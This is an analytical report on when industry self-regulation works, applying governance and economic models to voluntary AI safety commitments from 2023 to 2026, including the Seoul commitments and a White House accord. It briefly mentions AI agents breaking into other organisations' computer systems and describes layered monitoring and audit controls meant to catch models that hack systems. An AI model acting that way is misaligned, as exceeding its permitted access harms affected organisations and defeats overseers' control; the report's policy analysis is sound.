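# When industry self-regulation works, what metagovernance requires, and whether voluntary AI commitments meet the conditions

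## Self-regulation, governance networks and metagovernance

Industry self-regulation means that firms, or the associations they form, set and apply rules for their own conduct without a law that obliges them to. Craft guilds set professional standards independently of governments centuries ago, and advertisers, toy makers, video-game publishers and chemical companies have all run self-regulatory schemes in recent decades. Since 2023, frontier AI developers, the companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models, have made similar voluntary promises about safety, often at a government's request. A voluntary commitment is a public promise that no law obliges a firm or a government to make.

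Some of the older schemes worked and others achieved very little. Political scientists, economists and lawyers have tried to explain the difference and have developed a vocabulary for it.

### From self-regulation to state regulation

Lenox (2004), in *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities*, describes self-regulation as "the association of firms to voluntarily control their collective behavior". Steurer (2013), in *Disentangling governance*, says that self-regulating firms specify the rules, monitor their own conduct and enforce compliance without direct interference from the state or civil society. He adds that the rules must restrain the firm in the public interest. Without that requirement, the term would also cover ordinary management, such as a company setting and enforcing its own travel-expenses policy.

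Regulation ranges from self-regulation to state regulation, with co-regulation in between. An example of self-regulation is Responsible Care, a programme that the US Chemical Manufacturers Association launched in 1989 as public opinion of the industry declined. Australian commercial radio has examples of the other two. Its quotas for Australian music are in an industry code of practice, which is co-regulation, while the ban on tobacco advertising is a condition of every station's licence under the Broadcasting Services Act 1992, which is state regulation. The regulator, the Australian Communications and Media Authority, describes both rules as parts of one framework (ACMA 2012).

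The scale can be divided more finely. In training material for foreign regulators, ACMA (2014) sets out four rungs: guidelines that industry writes and polices, codes that industry writes and ACMA registers, standards that ACMA writes, and licence conditions that Parliament or ACMA sets. In *The Shadow of Hierarchy and New Modes of Governance*, Héritier and Lehmkuhl (2008) insert "regulated self-regulation" between pure self-regulation and co-regulation. Here private actors make policy within a framework set by legislation, as in a voluntary agreement that public authorities acknowledge.

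Writers disagree about where co-regulation starts. In a 2003 agreement, the European Union's institutions reserved the term for cases where a legislative act entrusts non-state parties with achieving its objectives. Steurer thinks this is too narrow and includes partnerships and negotiated agreements, such as those between the Dutch government and industry on the environment. A workable compromise is to use the term when firms and public authorities make or enforce rules together, usually with a law behind them. By that definition, a promise that a government requests and announces is still close to self-regulation if companies draft it and the government doesn't enforce it, even when a minister attends the signing.

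### Networks, and what "interactive governance" adds

The scale shows who makes and enforces the rules, but not how the parties deal with one another. To describe that, political scientists usually distinguish hierarchies, markets and networks.

In a hierarchy some actors issue authoritative decisions, such as court rulings or administrative orders, that others must obey. In a market actors respond to competition and need to agree only on the trade itself. In a network actors negotiate. Börzel (2012), in *How Much Statehood Does It Take*, notes that their commitment and compliance are voluntary, and that they can settle a conflict by bargaining, where they trade concessions while their preferences stay fixed, or by arguing, where persuasion may change those preferences.

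Markets, states and networks also fail in different ways. According to Jessop (2002), in *Governance and Metagovernance*, markets fail when they allocate resources inefficiently, states fail when they miss their goals, and networks fail when they become a "talking shop". His summary table has another row for secondary failures, which lists red tape for states and two question marks for networks.

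*The European Debate on Governance by Networks* (Torfing and Sørensen, 2014) gives the definition of a governance network that most scholars in the field accept. It is a lasting set of public and private actors who run their own operations but need one another's resources. They negotiate continually within shared rules and norms, and what they produce serves some public purpose. They also regulate themselves in the "shadow of hierarchy", meaning the threat of legislation if voluntary action fails. By this definition, a single meeting at which companies sign a statement is not yet a network, because nothing keeps the parties negotiating afterwards.

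Torfing, Peters and colleagues (2012), in *Interactive Governance*, use the wider term "interactive governance" for the process in which actors with diverging interests pursue common objectives by exchanging ideas, rules and resources. It covers networks, public-private partnerships and quasi-markets, where a public body buys services from private providers under contracts that both sides keep renegotiating. The term also shifts attention from the structure to the interaction inside it. Nobody is in charge of that interaction, so stalemate and the exclusion of people who ought to be present are constant dangers.

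### Metagovernance

Even when no one is in charge, someone may have to arrange the conditions under which the parties govern themselves. This is called metagovernance, and the idea developed in stages.

Jan Kooiman, a Dutch scholar of public administration, argues in *Governing as Governance* (2003) that no single agency can govern diverse, dynamic and complex areas legitimately and effectively by itself. Later writers repeat his short definition of metagovernance, the "governance of governance".

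Jessop, a British sociologist, argues that because markets, states and networks all fail, someone has to keep adjusting the combination. He describes this task, metagovernance, as the "judicious mixing of market, hierarchy, and networks". He thinks metagovernance is likely to fail too, because every practice is prone to failure.

Torfing and Sørensen narrowed the concept of metagovernance to deliberate attempts to facilitate, manage and direct more or less self-regulating processes without returning to bureaucratic rule-making and command. The metagovernor is usually a government, though they allow for other legitimate and well-resourced bodies. Sørensen and Torfing (2018) explain in *Governance on a bumpy road from enfant terrible to mature paradigm* that metagovernance is needed because networks seldom form spontaneously when a problem requires them, conflict inside them can prevent any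 compromise, and they can reach solutions that run against the aims of an elected government. The metagovernor's tools range from designing the forum to taking part in it.

How much steering is too much remains unsettled. The abstract of *Metagovernance* (2016), a chapter in the *Handbook on Theories of Governance*, defines metagovernance as steering that avoids undermining the participants' capacity for self-regulation "too much", but the definition gives no way to measure that limit.

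### The case for self-regulation and the standing objection

Advocates of self-regulation usually begin with industry's knowledge of its own technology. Héritier and Lehmkuhl report from a set of European case studies that governments could not have handled the technical problems of recycling paper and plastic without this expertise. Advocates also cite speed and flexibility, since firms can adjust to new conditions without waiting for a legislature. *New self-governance*, a theoretical paper on private standards, adds that private rules can cross national borders along with the market, that they offer a second chance when politics deadlocks, and that industry almost always knows better than government which goals are achievable. BBB National Programs' *Voluntary Review Is Not the Same Thing as AI Accountability* (2026) applies the argument from speed to AI, saying that technology evolves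 faster than legislation. BBB National Programs runs self-regulation schemes and so has an interest in this conclusion, though it denies that voluntary review of AI models amounts to self-regulation.

The European cases partly support the argument from expertise. Expertise helps most when the parties agree on a goal but don't know how to reach it. After the EU brought expert committees into securities regulation, it adopted its first framework directives faster than under the normal procedure. In energy, a forum of regulators and companies produced workable technical guidelines but did much less well at deciding who should bear a cost. Trade unions and employers' associations knew more about labour relations than the European Commission did, but their negotiations still stalled.

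The usual objection to self-regulation is that the firm knows more than its overseer and gains by doing less. Héritier and Lehmkuhl explain this with principal-agent theory, in which a principal (here the government) delegates a task to an agent (here the industry) that it cannot fully observe. The government may choose a partner whose competence or intentions it has misjudged (adverse selection). Once the arrangement is running, the partner may slacken because the government cannot see its effort (moral hazard).

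Suppose a firm saves an amount *c* by doing less than it promised, an overseer notices with probability *p*, and being caught costs the firm *L*. A firm that cares only about money will keep its promise when *pL* is at least *c*. Technical complexity lowers *p*, so Héritier and Lehmkuhl expect governments to have less control over firms in more complex fields. Complexity is also the main reason advocates give for self-regulation, so the cases for and against it tend to be strongest in the same industries.

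Self-regulation is also harder when several firms must act together. If an industry's good reputation protects every member, each firm does best by free riding, leaving the others to maintain it. Börzel observes that business associations rarely have the sanctions to stop this, and that societal self-coordination hardly ever occurs without a state in the background.

The record of actual schemes doesn't settle the dispute. The OECD's *Industry Self Regulation* draws on 23 case studies from sectors including advertising, toys, financial services and apps, but most had no independent evaluation, and the selection left out areas where self-regulation had not been effective. It therefore shows what successful schemes look like, but not how often schemes succeed. The Tuck School of Business's *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation* describes some schemes as apparently mere public relations.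 The Australian Law Reform Commission's *Factors in determining regulatory form* offers a rule of thumb that self-regulation may be feasible where the risk is low, no major public health or safety concern arises, and the market itself rewards compliance. AI developers who warn of severe risks from their own products are far from meeting these conditions.

### Four conditions

Four conditions recur in the research on when such arrangements arise and work.

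1. Capable actors: the private parties have the expertise, resources and organisation to take part.
2. Trust: the parties expect one another to deal honestly and keep their word.
3. Feasible compliance: the firms can actually do what they promise.
4. Metagovernance capacity: a government, or another body with enough standing, can steer the arrangement from outside.

None of the works discussed here lists all four conditions, so the list is a composite. Torfing and Sørensen come closest. They attribute the growth of interactive governance in Western Europe to strong and legitimate states that can manage networks and keep business interests from capturing them, well-organised private associations, and relatively high mutual trust. They trace this trust to the habit of governments, unions and employers settling policy together. That covers every condition except feasible compliance. They also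 say that ownership of a voluntary standard, meaning that those who must follow it feel it is theirs, is crucial for compliance, but ownership concerns whether firms are willing to comply, and willing firms may still be unable to. The third condition, feasible compliance, owes more to Jessop, who asks whether the thing to be governed could ever be manageable, even with adequate knowledge.

Börzel and Risse reach a similar conclusion by studying countries whose governments are too weak to impose rules. In *Governance Under Anarchy* (2021), they attribute effective governance in such places to social trust, legitimate governors and fair institutions fit for their purpose. They had argued earlier, in *Governance without a state* (2010), that other pressures can stand in for the shadow of hierarchy. The state's part in the fourth condition may therefore be smaller than the European experience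 suggests, although Börzel later concluded that these substitutes all rely on a functioning state somewhere, perhaps a foreign one.

Other sources list different conditions. Jessop's four include simplified models that still fit reality and a capacity for learning together. The Regulatory Review's *Two Cheers for Industry Self-Governance* names big customers, suppliers with high fixed costs and thin supplier margins, arguing that private standards hold when a supplier cannot afford to lose a buyer who insists on them. Tuck School of Business treats direct sanctions for defaulting firms as the most important condition. This emphasis on sanctions is the most serious challenge to the original list of four, which has no separate entry for monitoring and punishment. A capable metagovernor can supply both, but so can an industry body or a large customer, and a scheme could meet all four conditions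 on paper without anyone monitoring compliance.

### What makes an arrangement emerge, and what makes it effective

The lists differ partly because they were written for different purposes. Torfing and Sørensen were mainly explaining why networks became common, while ACMA's *Optimal conditions for effective self- and co-regulatory arrangements* (2015, third edition; first published in 2010) concerns how well arrangements operate. A factor that leads firms to join an arrangement does not necessarily make them comply with it.

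In the European case studies, makers of PVC plastic and makers of paper both took up environmental self-regulation under threat of new or tighter legislation. Afterwards, the European Commission did not monitor either industry strictly or penalise shortfalls. The PVC scheme was ineffective, but the paper scheme did better because strong market incentives made up for the missing supervision. Since both schemes began under the same kind of pressure, that pressure cannot explain why their results differed.

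Early research on governance networks focused on how they form, and Torfing and Sørensen complained in 2014 that there were many qualitative case studies but a "profound lack" of comparison between countries. In the narrower field of local environmental projects, by contrast, few researchers have explored the conditions under which collaboration emerges, according to *Metagoverning the Co-Creation of Green Transitions* (2024).

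"Effective" can also mean different things. Héritier and Lehmkuhl count a policy as performing well if the parties reach decisions and take first steps to carry them out, such as spending money or hiring staff. They do not consider long-term changes in behaviour. A stricter test is additionality, the part of a promised action that would not have happened without the promise. An industry that pledges what its members already do can pass the first test without any additionality.

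The four conditions differ in how much they affect whether a voluntary arrangement emerges and whether it works. Capable actors and trust help an arrangement start and continue to matter afterwards. Metagovernance capacity also matters at both stages, but the government has to convene and press firms at the beginning and supervise them later. Feasible compliance almost entirely affects whether the arrangement works, since firms can sign a promise that they have no means of keeping. A long list of signatures is therefore good evidence that an arrangement has emerged, but very weak evidence that it works.

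## The voluntary commitments on AI, 2023 to 2026

Since July 2023, governments and AI companies have issued six main voluntary texts on AI safety. Companies signed four, and only political leaders signed the other two.

| Instrument | Who signed | What they promised or asked for | How precisely | Who checks | After a breach |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House commitments, July 2023 | 7 companies, 8 more in September 2023, Apple in July 2024 | Eight promises on safety testing, security and public trust | Broad aims, no test of fulfilment | No one | No penalty |
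| Bletchley Declaration, November 2023 | 28 countries and the EU | To study the risks of frontier AI together and keep meeting | Broad aims | No one | No penalty |
| Seoul Frontier AI Safety Commitments, May 2024 | 16 companies | To publish a safety framework, set risk thresholds and stop if a model cannot stay below them | A due date and required contents, but each company sets its own thresholds | Each company, with as much outside help as it chooses | No penalty |
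| A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models, 21 September 2026 | 22 leaders, from 20 countries and the European Commission | An appeal for testing, incident reporting and perhaps a new international institution | Broad aims, no dates | No one | Not binding |
| White House Accord on Super Intelligence, 29 September 2026 | 6 companies and President Trump | Internal controls, a team to check them, an outside audit and a board committee | Four named steps, with dates added in December | An auditor that each company hires | No legal enforcement |
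| Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, 9 November 2026 | 6 governments, 10 companies, 4 civil-society bodies | Shared risk management, accountability and early warning | Three general commitments | Unclear | Not binding |

### The 2023 White House commitments

In May 2023 President Biden and Vice President Harris met the chief executives of Google, Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI. On 21 July the White House announced promises from those four companies and from Amazon, Inflection and Meta. Its fact sheet, *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023), lists eight promises under three headings.

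Under safety, the companies promised to test their systems before release, partly with independent experts, and to share what they learn about risks with one another, governments, civil society and academics. Under security, they promised to protect unreleased model weights, the learned numbers that let anyone who has them run the model, and to make it easier for outsiders to find and report vulnerabilities. The last four promises, under public trust, were to develop watermarks or similar signs that content is AI-generated, to report publicly what their systems can and cannot do, to research societal risks such as bias and loss of privacy, and to build AI that helps with problems such as cancer and climate change.

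Eight more companies joined in September 2023: Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI. Apple followed in July 2024. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) traces how the scope changed between the first two rounds. The July 2023 text covered models "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier", while the September text covered models more powerful than the signatory's own previous best. If a company that trails the leaders makes a model that beats its own previous best but not the best on the market, only the September wording covers it.

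Neither version gives a way to decide whether a company has kept its promises. To score the companies, Wang and colleagues had to write 30 yes-or-no indicators based on the text of the eight promises. One is whether a company "empowers" its trust and safety teams, but the commitments don't specify how much staff or authority that requires. The same promises also applied to very different businesses, so some companies that largely do not develop models promised to guard model weights.

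The White House set up no mechanism to monitor the commitments. Only the sixth, on public reporting, obliged companies to publish anything, so outsiders often cannot tell whether a company has kept the others. The companies said they intended to keep the commitments until regulations on the same issues came into force. The administration announced at the same time that it was preparing an executive order and would pursue legislation. Donald Trump later rescinded the order, but the companies' commitments remained in place.

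### The summits at Bletchley, Seoul and Paris

The White House consulted 20 other governments about the 2023 commitments, and in November of that year Britain hosted the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. There the European Union and 28 countries, including the United States and China, agreed on the Bletchley Declaration. They recognised that the most capable AI models could cause serious and even catastrophic harm, and resolved to build a shared scientific understanding of the risks, develop national policies based on it, and meet again. They also agreed that developers bear a particularly strong responsibility for safety testing, but no company signed the declaration, and it contains no thresholds or inspection arrangements.

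Sixteen companies signed the *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (UK and Republic of Korea governments, 2024) at the next summit, which Britain and South Korea hosted in May 2024. Nine are American: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Meta, Amazon, IBM, Inflection AI and xAI. The others are Cohere from Canada, Mistral AI from France, Samsung Electronics and Naver from South Korea, G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute from the United Arab Emirates, and Zhipu.ai from China. All 16 affirmed a list of current best practices that closely follows the eight White House promises, and also agreed to publish a safety framework focused on severe risks.

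A safety framework is a company's account of which dangers would be intolerable and what it will do as its models approach them. The Seoul text requires several steps:

1. The company assesses the risks of a model before deployment and, as appropriate, before and during training.
2. It sets thresholds at which a severe risk would be intolerable unless adequately mitigated, and monitors how close the model is to them.
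3. It explains which safeguards will keep the risk below each threshold.
4. It sets out in advance what it will do if a model reaches a threshold. In the extreme case, where no safeguard is enough, the company commits "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all".

Suppose a company decides that a model must never give an untrained person substantial help in making a biological weapon. It would have to describe that threshold, test the model against it, and add safeguards if the model came close, such as filters on dangerous answers or tighter security around the weights. If the model still exceeded the threshold, the company would be committed to holding it back.

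The Seoul commitments are more precise about procedure than the White House ones. They include a condition for stopping, and the companies accepted that it should be possible to assess whether a model has breached a threshold. But each company chooses its own thresholds, with input from its home government only "as appropriate", so two companies could satisfy the text with very different tolerances for the same danger. A company may also revise its approach later if it explains the change publicly.

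The commitments on outside scrutiny are similarly flexible. The companies promised to be publicly transparent about how they implement the commitments, except where this would increase risk or reveal commercial information out of proportion to the benefit to society. They also promised to share more detail with trusted actors, including their home governments, as appropriate, and to explain how, "if at all", outsiders take part in assessing their models and their adherence to the framework. A company could keep this last promise by stating openly that it involves no outsiders.

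The idea of a safety framework came from the companies. Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, and OpenAI published a first version of its Preparedness Framework that December. All 16 signatories of the Seoul commitments then agreed to have a safety framework by the following summit, in France.

That summit, the AI Action Summit, took place in Paris on 10 and 11 February 2025, and its joint statement had a different emphasis. The *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (Prime Minister's Office, 2025), as released in Canada, covers safety alongside access to AI, energy use, jobs and market concentration. According to *4 Takeaways from the Paris AI Summit* (Jackson, 2025), 61 countries, including China, signed the non-binding text. The United States and Britain declined. Vice President J.D. Vance criticised European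 over-regulation, while the British government cited concerns about national security and global governance.

Two later schemes are voluntary to join but more closely tied to government. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI helps companies show that they comply with the AI Act. In the US, an executive order of June 2026 created a framework that lets the government vet the most advanced models for up to a month before release (Newsday, 2026).

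### The UN-week call and the Paris Call

New declarations followed in autumn 2026, after AI agents had broken into other organisations' computer systems. On 21 September, as leaders gathered for the UN General Assembly, Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, and Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, launched a joint statement, which the President of the Republic of Finland published as *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026).

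Counts of the statement's supporters vary. The published list has 22 names from 20 countries and the European Commission, because both the president and the prime minister of Finland signed. A day later, *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026) counted 21 countries plus the Commission. The signatories include Germany, Canada, Australia, Singapore, Kenya and South Africa. The United States, China, Britain and France were absent at the launch, according to the Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026). Other leaders can still endorse the statement.

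The leaders asked companies to develop transparent safety protocols, including "mandatory pre-deployment testing", and to give qualified independent evaluators enough access to assess risks. They asked governments and regional organisations to coordinate standards, share reports of serious incidents, and make sure countries in every region can obtain expertise and trusted evaluation. They asked UN member states to explore an international institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene governments when a model crosses a capability threshold.

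"Mandatory" is weaker here than it looks because the leaders addressed it to companies. A company can make a test compulsory for its staff, but only a law can make it compulsory for the company, and the leaders did not promise to pass one. They also did not specify any thresholds or set up the new institution, which other states would first have to agree to explore.

The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, which French officials led, brought companies and governments together in one text on 9 November. Haber's *Yapay zeka risklerine karşı ortak adım* (2026) gives the signatories from a statement by the Canadian prime minister's office. The governments were Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Norway and the Netherlands, and the companies were Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI, Sakana AI and Synthesia. Four civil-society organisations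 also signed: LawZero, SaferAI, AI Safety Connect and the French research institute Ifri. (Global News' *Canada joins AI safety declaration but without ‘teeth,’ what can it do?* counts Japan among the first governments as well, but Japan is not on the Canadian list.)

The signatories committed to creating a common framework for evaluating advanced models and managing their risks, holding everyone in the AI industry to principles of responsibility and accountability, and sharing information and building early-warning systems. Global News reports that they also plan a public repository of risk assessments in a standard format, so that readers can compare companies' models. According to BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security*, the companies also agreed to allow some independent testing and to shut systems down when things go wrong. BetaKit reports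 that it is unclear how anyone would enforce the agreement, and that neither Google nor Meta signed it.

Only Anthropic and OpenAI have signed all four instruments open to companies. Microsoft signed all but the Accord, and Google and Meta signed all but the Paris Call.

### The White House Accord on Super Intelligence

President Trump signed the Accord at the White House on 29 September 2026, eight days after the UN-week call, with Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI (now part of SpaceX) and Jensen Huang of Nvidia. Its subtitle is "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". "Super intelligence" here means AI, because on the same day Trump ordered the executive branch to use the new term in place of "artificial intelligence".

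Several executives came to the White House but did not sign the accord, including Satya Nadella of Microsoft, Lisa Su of the chipmaker AMD, Amazon's founder Jeff Bezos, and Alex Karp and Shyam Sankar of Palantir, according to the Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*.

The document runs to a single page. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes most of it, including the four "layers of controls and audits" that the companies accepted:

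1. Internal controls. Each company monitors the capabilities and alignment of its models (whether they behave as intended) during training and deployment. The controls cover areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and must ensure that models do not hack or enter technical systems in unintended ways.
2. An internal team. The company empowers staff to make sure that the controls, monitoring and detection work, and that someone fixes any problems.
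3. An external auditor or evaluator. An independent outsider assesses whether the same controls work as intended.
4. A board committee. An independent committee of the company's directors oversees the work, receives reports from the internal team and the outside auditors, and ensures that the company fixes what they find.

Each layer checks the one before it. If the monitoring tools missed an agent breaking into another firm's network, the internal team should notice the gap. If the team missed it or kept quiet, the auditor should find it, and the directors should make management act.

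The wording varies in strength. The signatories open by stating their belief that every company "is responsible for developing its own technology safely". The layers are instructions that begin with verbs such as "implement", "empower" and "designate", and the Hindustan Times paraphrases them as things companies "should" do or "are expected to" do. The signatories make their clearest promise at the end, that "each of our companies are committed to doing this", whether or not a law requires it.

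IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign ‘super intelligence’ accord* quotes the line on legislation that comes just before that promise: "Over time, it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations." The line sets no date and does not commit the president to propose a bill or the companies to support one.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to establish standards and best practices. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the Accord neither creates a common auditor nor prescribes a testing method, so much of the detail depends on those meetings. Zuckerberg called the document a starting point for industry-wide standards. Trump described the arrangement as companies "policing each other", although in the four layers each company polices itself and hires its own auditor. He also called the Accord "morally binding", but it is not legally enforceable.

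A few days later, on 4 October, Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force, a group of senior officials, to coordinate federal policy, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). He gave it 120 days to report on AI's risks and opportunities. The director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, chairs it.

On 3 December members of the force met representatives of all six companies and agreed on the first deadlines, which CNA (2026) reported from a White House statement. By 31 December 2026 each company is to form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a process for putting the technical controls in place. By 31 January 2027 it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls, and it "will aim" to have its independent board committee meet to review compliance with the Accord.

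The companies committed to the January standards, but the board meeting is only a goal. The auditor deadline covers only hiring. Stan (2026) notes in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. A company could therefore meet every date on the list before any outsider had completed an assessment.

### What the 2026 text adds to the 2023 one

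Of the six companies in the Accord, all but xAI had also signed the 2023 commitments. The journalist David Sanger (2026) found the two agreements closely alike because in both, the companies agreed to monitor themselves while federal rules lagged behind the technology.

The Accord's main addition is a structure for checking. In 2023 the companies promised that independent experts would take part in testing their systems before release, to find out whether a particular model is dangerous. Under the Accord, an outsider assesses the company's controls to find out whether the company would notice a dangerous model. The White House text also did not include the internal team or the board committee, though Crowell & Moring observe that many developers already had internal safety teams.

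Sanger describes the addition as an agreement to embed outside experts in the companies' development process, with the power to blow the whistle, on the model of the International Atomic Energy Agency's inspectors. The published wording of the four layers is weaker. The outsider carries out "independent assessments" and reports to a committee of the company's own board. The layers don't give the outsider a right to alert the government or the public, or require anyone to publish the results.

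Under the Accord, monitoring also lasts longer and covers different risks. The 2023 promise on testing applied before release, while the Accord's controls apply during training and deployment as well. Much of the 2023 fact sheet concerned what people might do with AI or what AI might do to society, such as fraud, bias and loss of privacy. The Accord keeps the biological, chemical and cyber dangers and adds a specific promise about models that hack into systems on their own. The 2023 commitments had touched on this only by including "autonomous system control" among the risks to test for.

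The four layers leave out earlier promises on watermarks, public reports on a model's capabilities and limits, research on bias and privacy, and sharing information with governments and academics. They also leave out protection of model weights, which the companies promised in both 2023 and Seoul, and the Seoul promise to withhold a model whose risks remain above a threshold. Under the Accord, a company must fix the problems that its auditors find, but it does not commit to stop training or selling the model in the meantime.

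## Why firms volunteer: the threat of legislation

Keeping a voluntary commitment costs money, so economists ask what a firm gains from it. Fleckinger and Glachant (2010), in *Negotiating a Voluntary Agreement When Firms Self-Regulate*, divide the motives into two groups. Some firms volunteer because customers, staff or investors reward good conduct. Others volunteer because they expect a promise to prevent a law or shape it. Governments can influence this second, political motive directly, and a simple formula describes it.

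### What a firm will pay to avoid a law

Segerson and Miceli (1997), in *Voluntary Approaches to Environmental Protection*, modelled a regulator that offers a polluter a voluntary agreement while a law looms in the background. If the firm refuses, the legislature may or may not pass the law. Call the chance of the law *p*, the effort it would demand *L*, and the cost of any amount of effort *C*. A firm that refuses expects to pay *p* × *C(L)*, so it will accept any voluntary effort that costs no more than that. The most it will accept is the effort *v* at which

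*C(v)* = *p* × *C(L)*

Suppose *x* units of effort cost a firm *x*², so that each unit costs more than the one before, and a proposed law would require 10 units at a cost of 100. If the law has an even chance of passing, the firm expects to pay 50 if it doesn't volunteer, so it will volunteer up to the square root of 50, or about 7.1 units. A government that waited for the law would get 10 units half the time and nothing otherwise, an average of 5.

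The agreement gets more out of the firm than waiting does because the last units cost the most. For an expected cost of 50, the firm can do 7.1 units for certain, or it can wait and face an even chance of doing all 10 or none, which averages only 5. If every unit cost the same, the agreement would have no advantage.

If the chance of a law falls to 0.1, the firm expects to pay only 10 and will volunteer about 3.2 units. With this cost function, *v* = *L* × √*p*, so a firm facing a law one-fifth as likely to pass will still volunteer almost half as much. Halving the law's requirement, *L*, halves what the firm will volunteer, while halving the law's probability, *p*, reduces it by only about 30%. A firm that wants to promise less therefore gains more from lobbying to weaken a bill than from cutting the bill's chance of passing by the same proportion.

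### What the formula assumes

The firm would agree to at most 7.1 units, and to that much only if the government has all the bargaining power. Fleckinger and Glachant show that there is also a floor, the least the government would accept instead of trying to legislate. Suppose each unit of effort brings society a benefit of 20. The net benefit, after subtracting the firm's cost, then peaks at 100 with 10 units of effort. If a law has an even chance of passing, the government can expect a net benefit of 50 from trying to legislate, and a voluntary commitment of 2.9 units would give the same 50 with certainty.

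| Chance of a law | Most the firm will accept | Average effort if the government waits | Least the government will accept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 3.2 | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| 0.5 | 7.1 | 5.0 | 2.9 |
| 0.9 | 9.5 | 9.0 | 6.8 |

The last column leaves out the cost of passing a law, and including it would lower the floor further. In every row, a firm that dictates the text can agree to less effort than waiting would have produced on average. An agreement signed under threat therefore does not guarantee a good result for the public.

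The formula also describes a single firm. Segerson and Miceli found that with several firms, free riding can make an agreement less likely. Dawson and Segerson's *Voluntary Agreements with Industries* (2003) gives an example in which the agreement survives anyway. Two identical firms each emit 10 units of pollution, and the regulator wants the total down from 20 to 16. If they miss the target, it will tax emissions at $4 a unit, which leaves each firm with a profit of $64. If both firms cut to 8 units, each earns $96. If one firm stays at 10 and the other cuts to 6, the first earns $100 and the second $84. Each firm would prefer that the other make the whole cut, but if neither cuts, both pay the tax. In equilibrium, one firm makes the whole cut while the other free rides, because $84 is still better than the $64 it would earn under the tax.

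That result depends on pollution cuts adding up, so that one firm's cuts can make up for another's inaction. Precautions against an AI accident mostly don't add up this way, since a careful developer cannot undo a break-in by a careless developer's agents. One free rider in AI can prompt legislation that applies to every firm, which gives the careful firms less reason to spend money on avoiding it.

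Segerson and Miceli treat the chance of a law as fixed. In Fleckinger and Glachant's model, the regulator can raise that chance by gathering evidence and persuading legislators, and the firm moves first. In the example above, a firm that voluntarily does 3 units already provides 51 of the 100 in net benefit, so a law could add only 49, and the regulator has about half as much reason to push for one. If raising the chance of a law to *p* costs the regulator 100 × *p*², the chance it aims for drops from 0.5 to about 0.25, and the most the firm would accept in a later agreement drops from 7.1 units to 5.6.

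Fleckinger and Glachant conclude that self-regulation of this kind makes society worse off when a negotiated agreement follows, and better off when the government can only legislate. They add that self-regulation makes no difference to welfare if the regulator can influence how strict the law is but not how likely it is to pass. The order of events in AI matches the first case, since Anthropic and OpenAI published their own safety frameworks in 2023, before governments negotiated the Seoul commitments. This order is equally consistent with a strategy to weaken what governments would eventually demand and with sincere concern about the risks.

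The firm must also expect to keep its word. Glachant (2004), in *Voluntary agreements under endogenous legislative threats and imperfect enforcement*, notes that such agreements are usually not binding. If a firm can sign one, escape the law and then do little, it spends almost nothing on keeping its commitment, whatever the formula gives for *v*.

### PVC and paper in Europe

Héritier and Eckert (2008), in *New Modes of Governance in the Shadow of Hierarchy*, tested how the threat of legislation affects industries. They compared the PVC plastic and paper industries at the EU, German and UK levels, six cases in all, and conducted 46 interviews. They examined six hypotheses about what starts self-regulation and what makes it perform well. One was that firms begin to regulate themselves when a government takes the first steps towards passing or tightening a law. Another was that self-regulation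 performs better the more rigorously the government controls it. They also considered campaign groups and market incentives as other possible explanations.

The PVC and paper industries both made voluntary recycling commitments under threat of legislation. The paper industry met its target. The PVC industry had promised to recycle 200,000 tonnes of used PVC a year by 2010, and at the midterm it had reached 38,800 tonnes, about a fifth of that.

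Héritier and Eckert attribute the gap between the paper and PVC schemes to market incentives. Paper mills buy used paper as a raw material, so much of the recycling pays for itself. Old PVC comes out of window frames and pipes in small amounts and is expensive to collect and sort. The paper scheme was the more successful of the two, but it is weaker evidence that threats work, because the mills might have recycled much of that paper without any promise.

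Héritier and Eckert also found that the threat faded once the industries had pre-empted the law. Firms know that a government that accepts a promise usually shelves its draft law, and that to revive it officials must gather the evidence, consult and find a majority again. In the worked example, a firm that promised 7.1 units when the chance of a law was 0.5 must go on paying 50 a year to keep its promise. If the chance then falls to 0.1, it is paying 50 to avoid an expected cost of 10, and a firm that cares only about money will reduce its effort towards 3.2 units. Héritier and Lehmkuhl summarise the two cases as showing that even carrying out the promises requires at least a weak threat from government, and that monitoring by non-governmental organisations is not enough.

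The PVC industry later did better than its midterm figure suggested. Vinyl 2010's *Progress Report 2011* (2011), the scheme's final report, puts recycling in 2010 at 260,842 tonnes, which is 220,000 more than in 1999 and above the target. The industry also cut its use of lead-based stabilisers by 75.9% after 2000, against a target of 50%. These are the industry's own figures, and they don't show whether officials had renewed the pressure. Still, the industry had promised a specific amount by a specific date, so the midterm shortfall was plain, and there were five years left to close it.

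The Boston College research brief *Evaluating the role of voluntary programs vs. the threat of environmental regulation* reports that voluntary commitments had little effect on emissions, while the threat of regulation reduced them significantly. *Voluntary Pollution Control under Threat of Regulation* (Segerson, 2018) reviews the wider literature. It notes that several scholars think voluntary approaches work best under a strong threat, but warns that threats raise problems that financial incentives do not.

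### A threat that made self-regulation collapse

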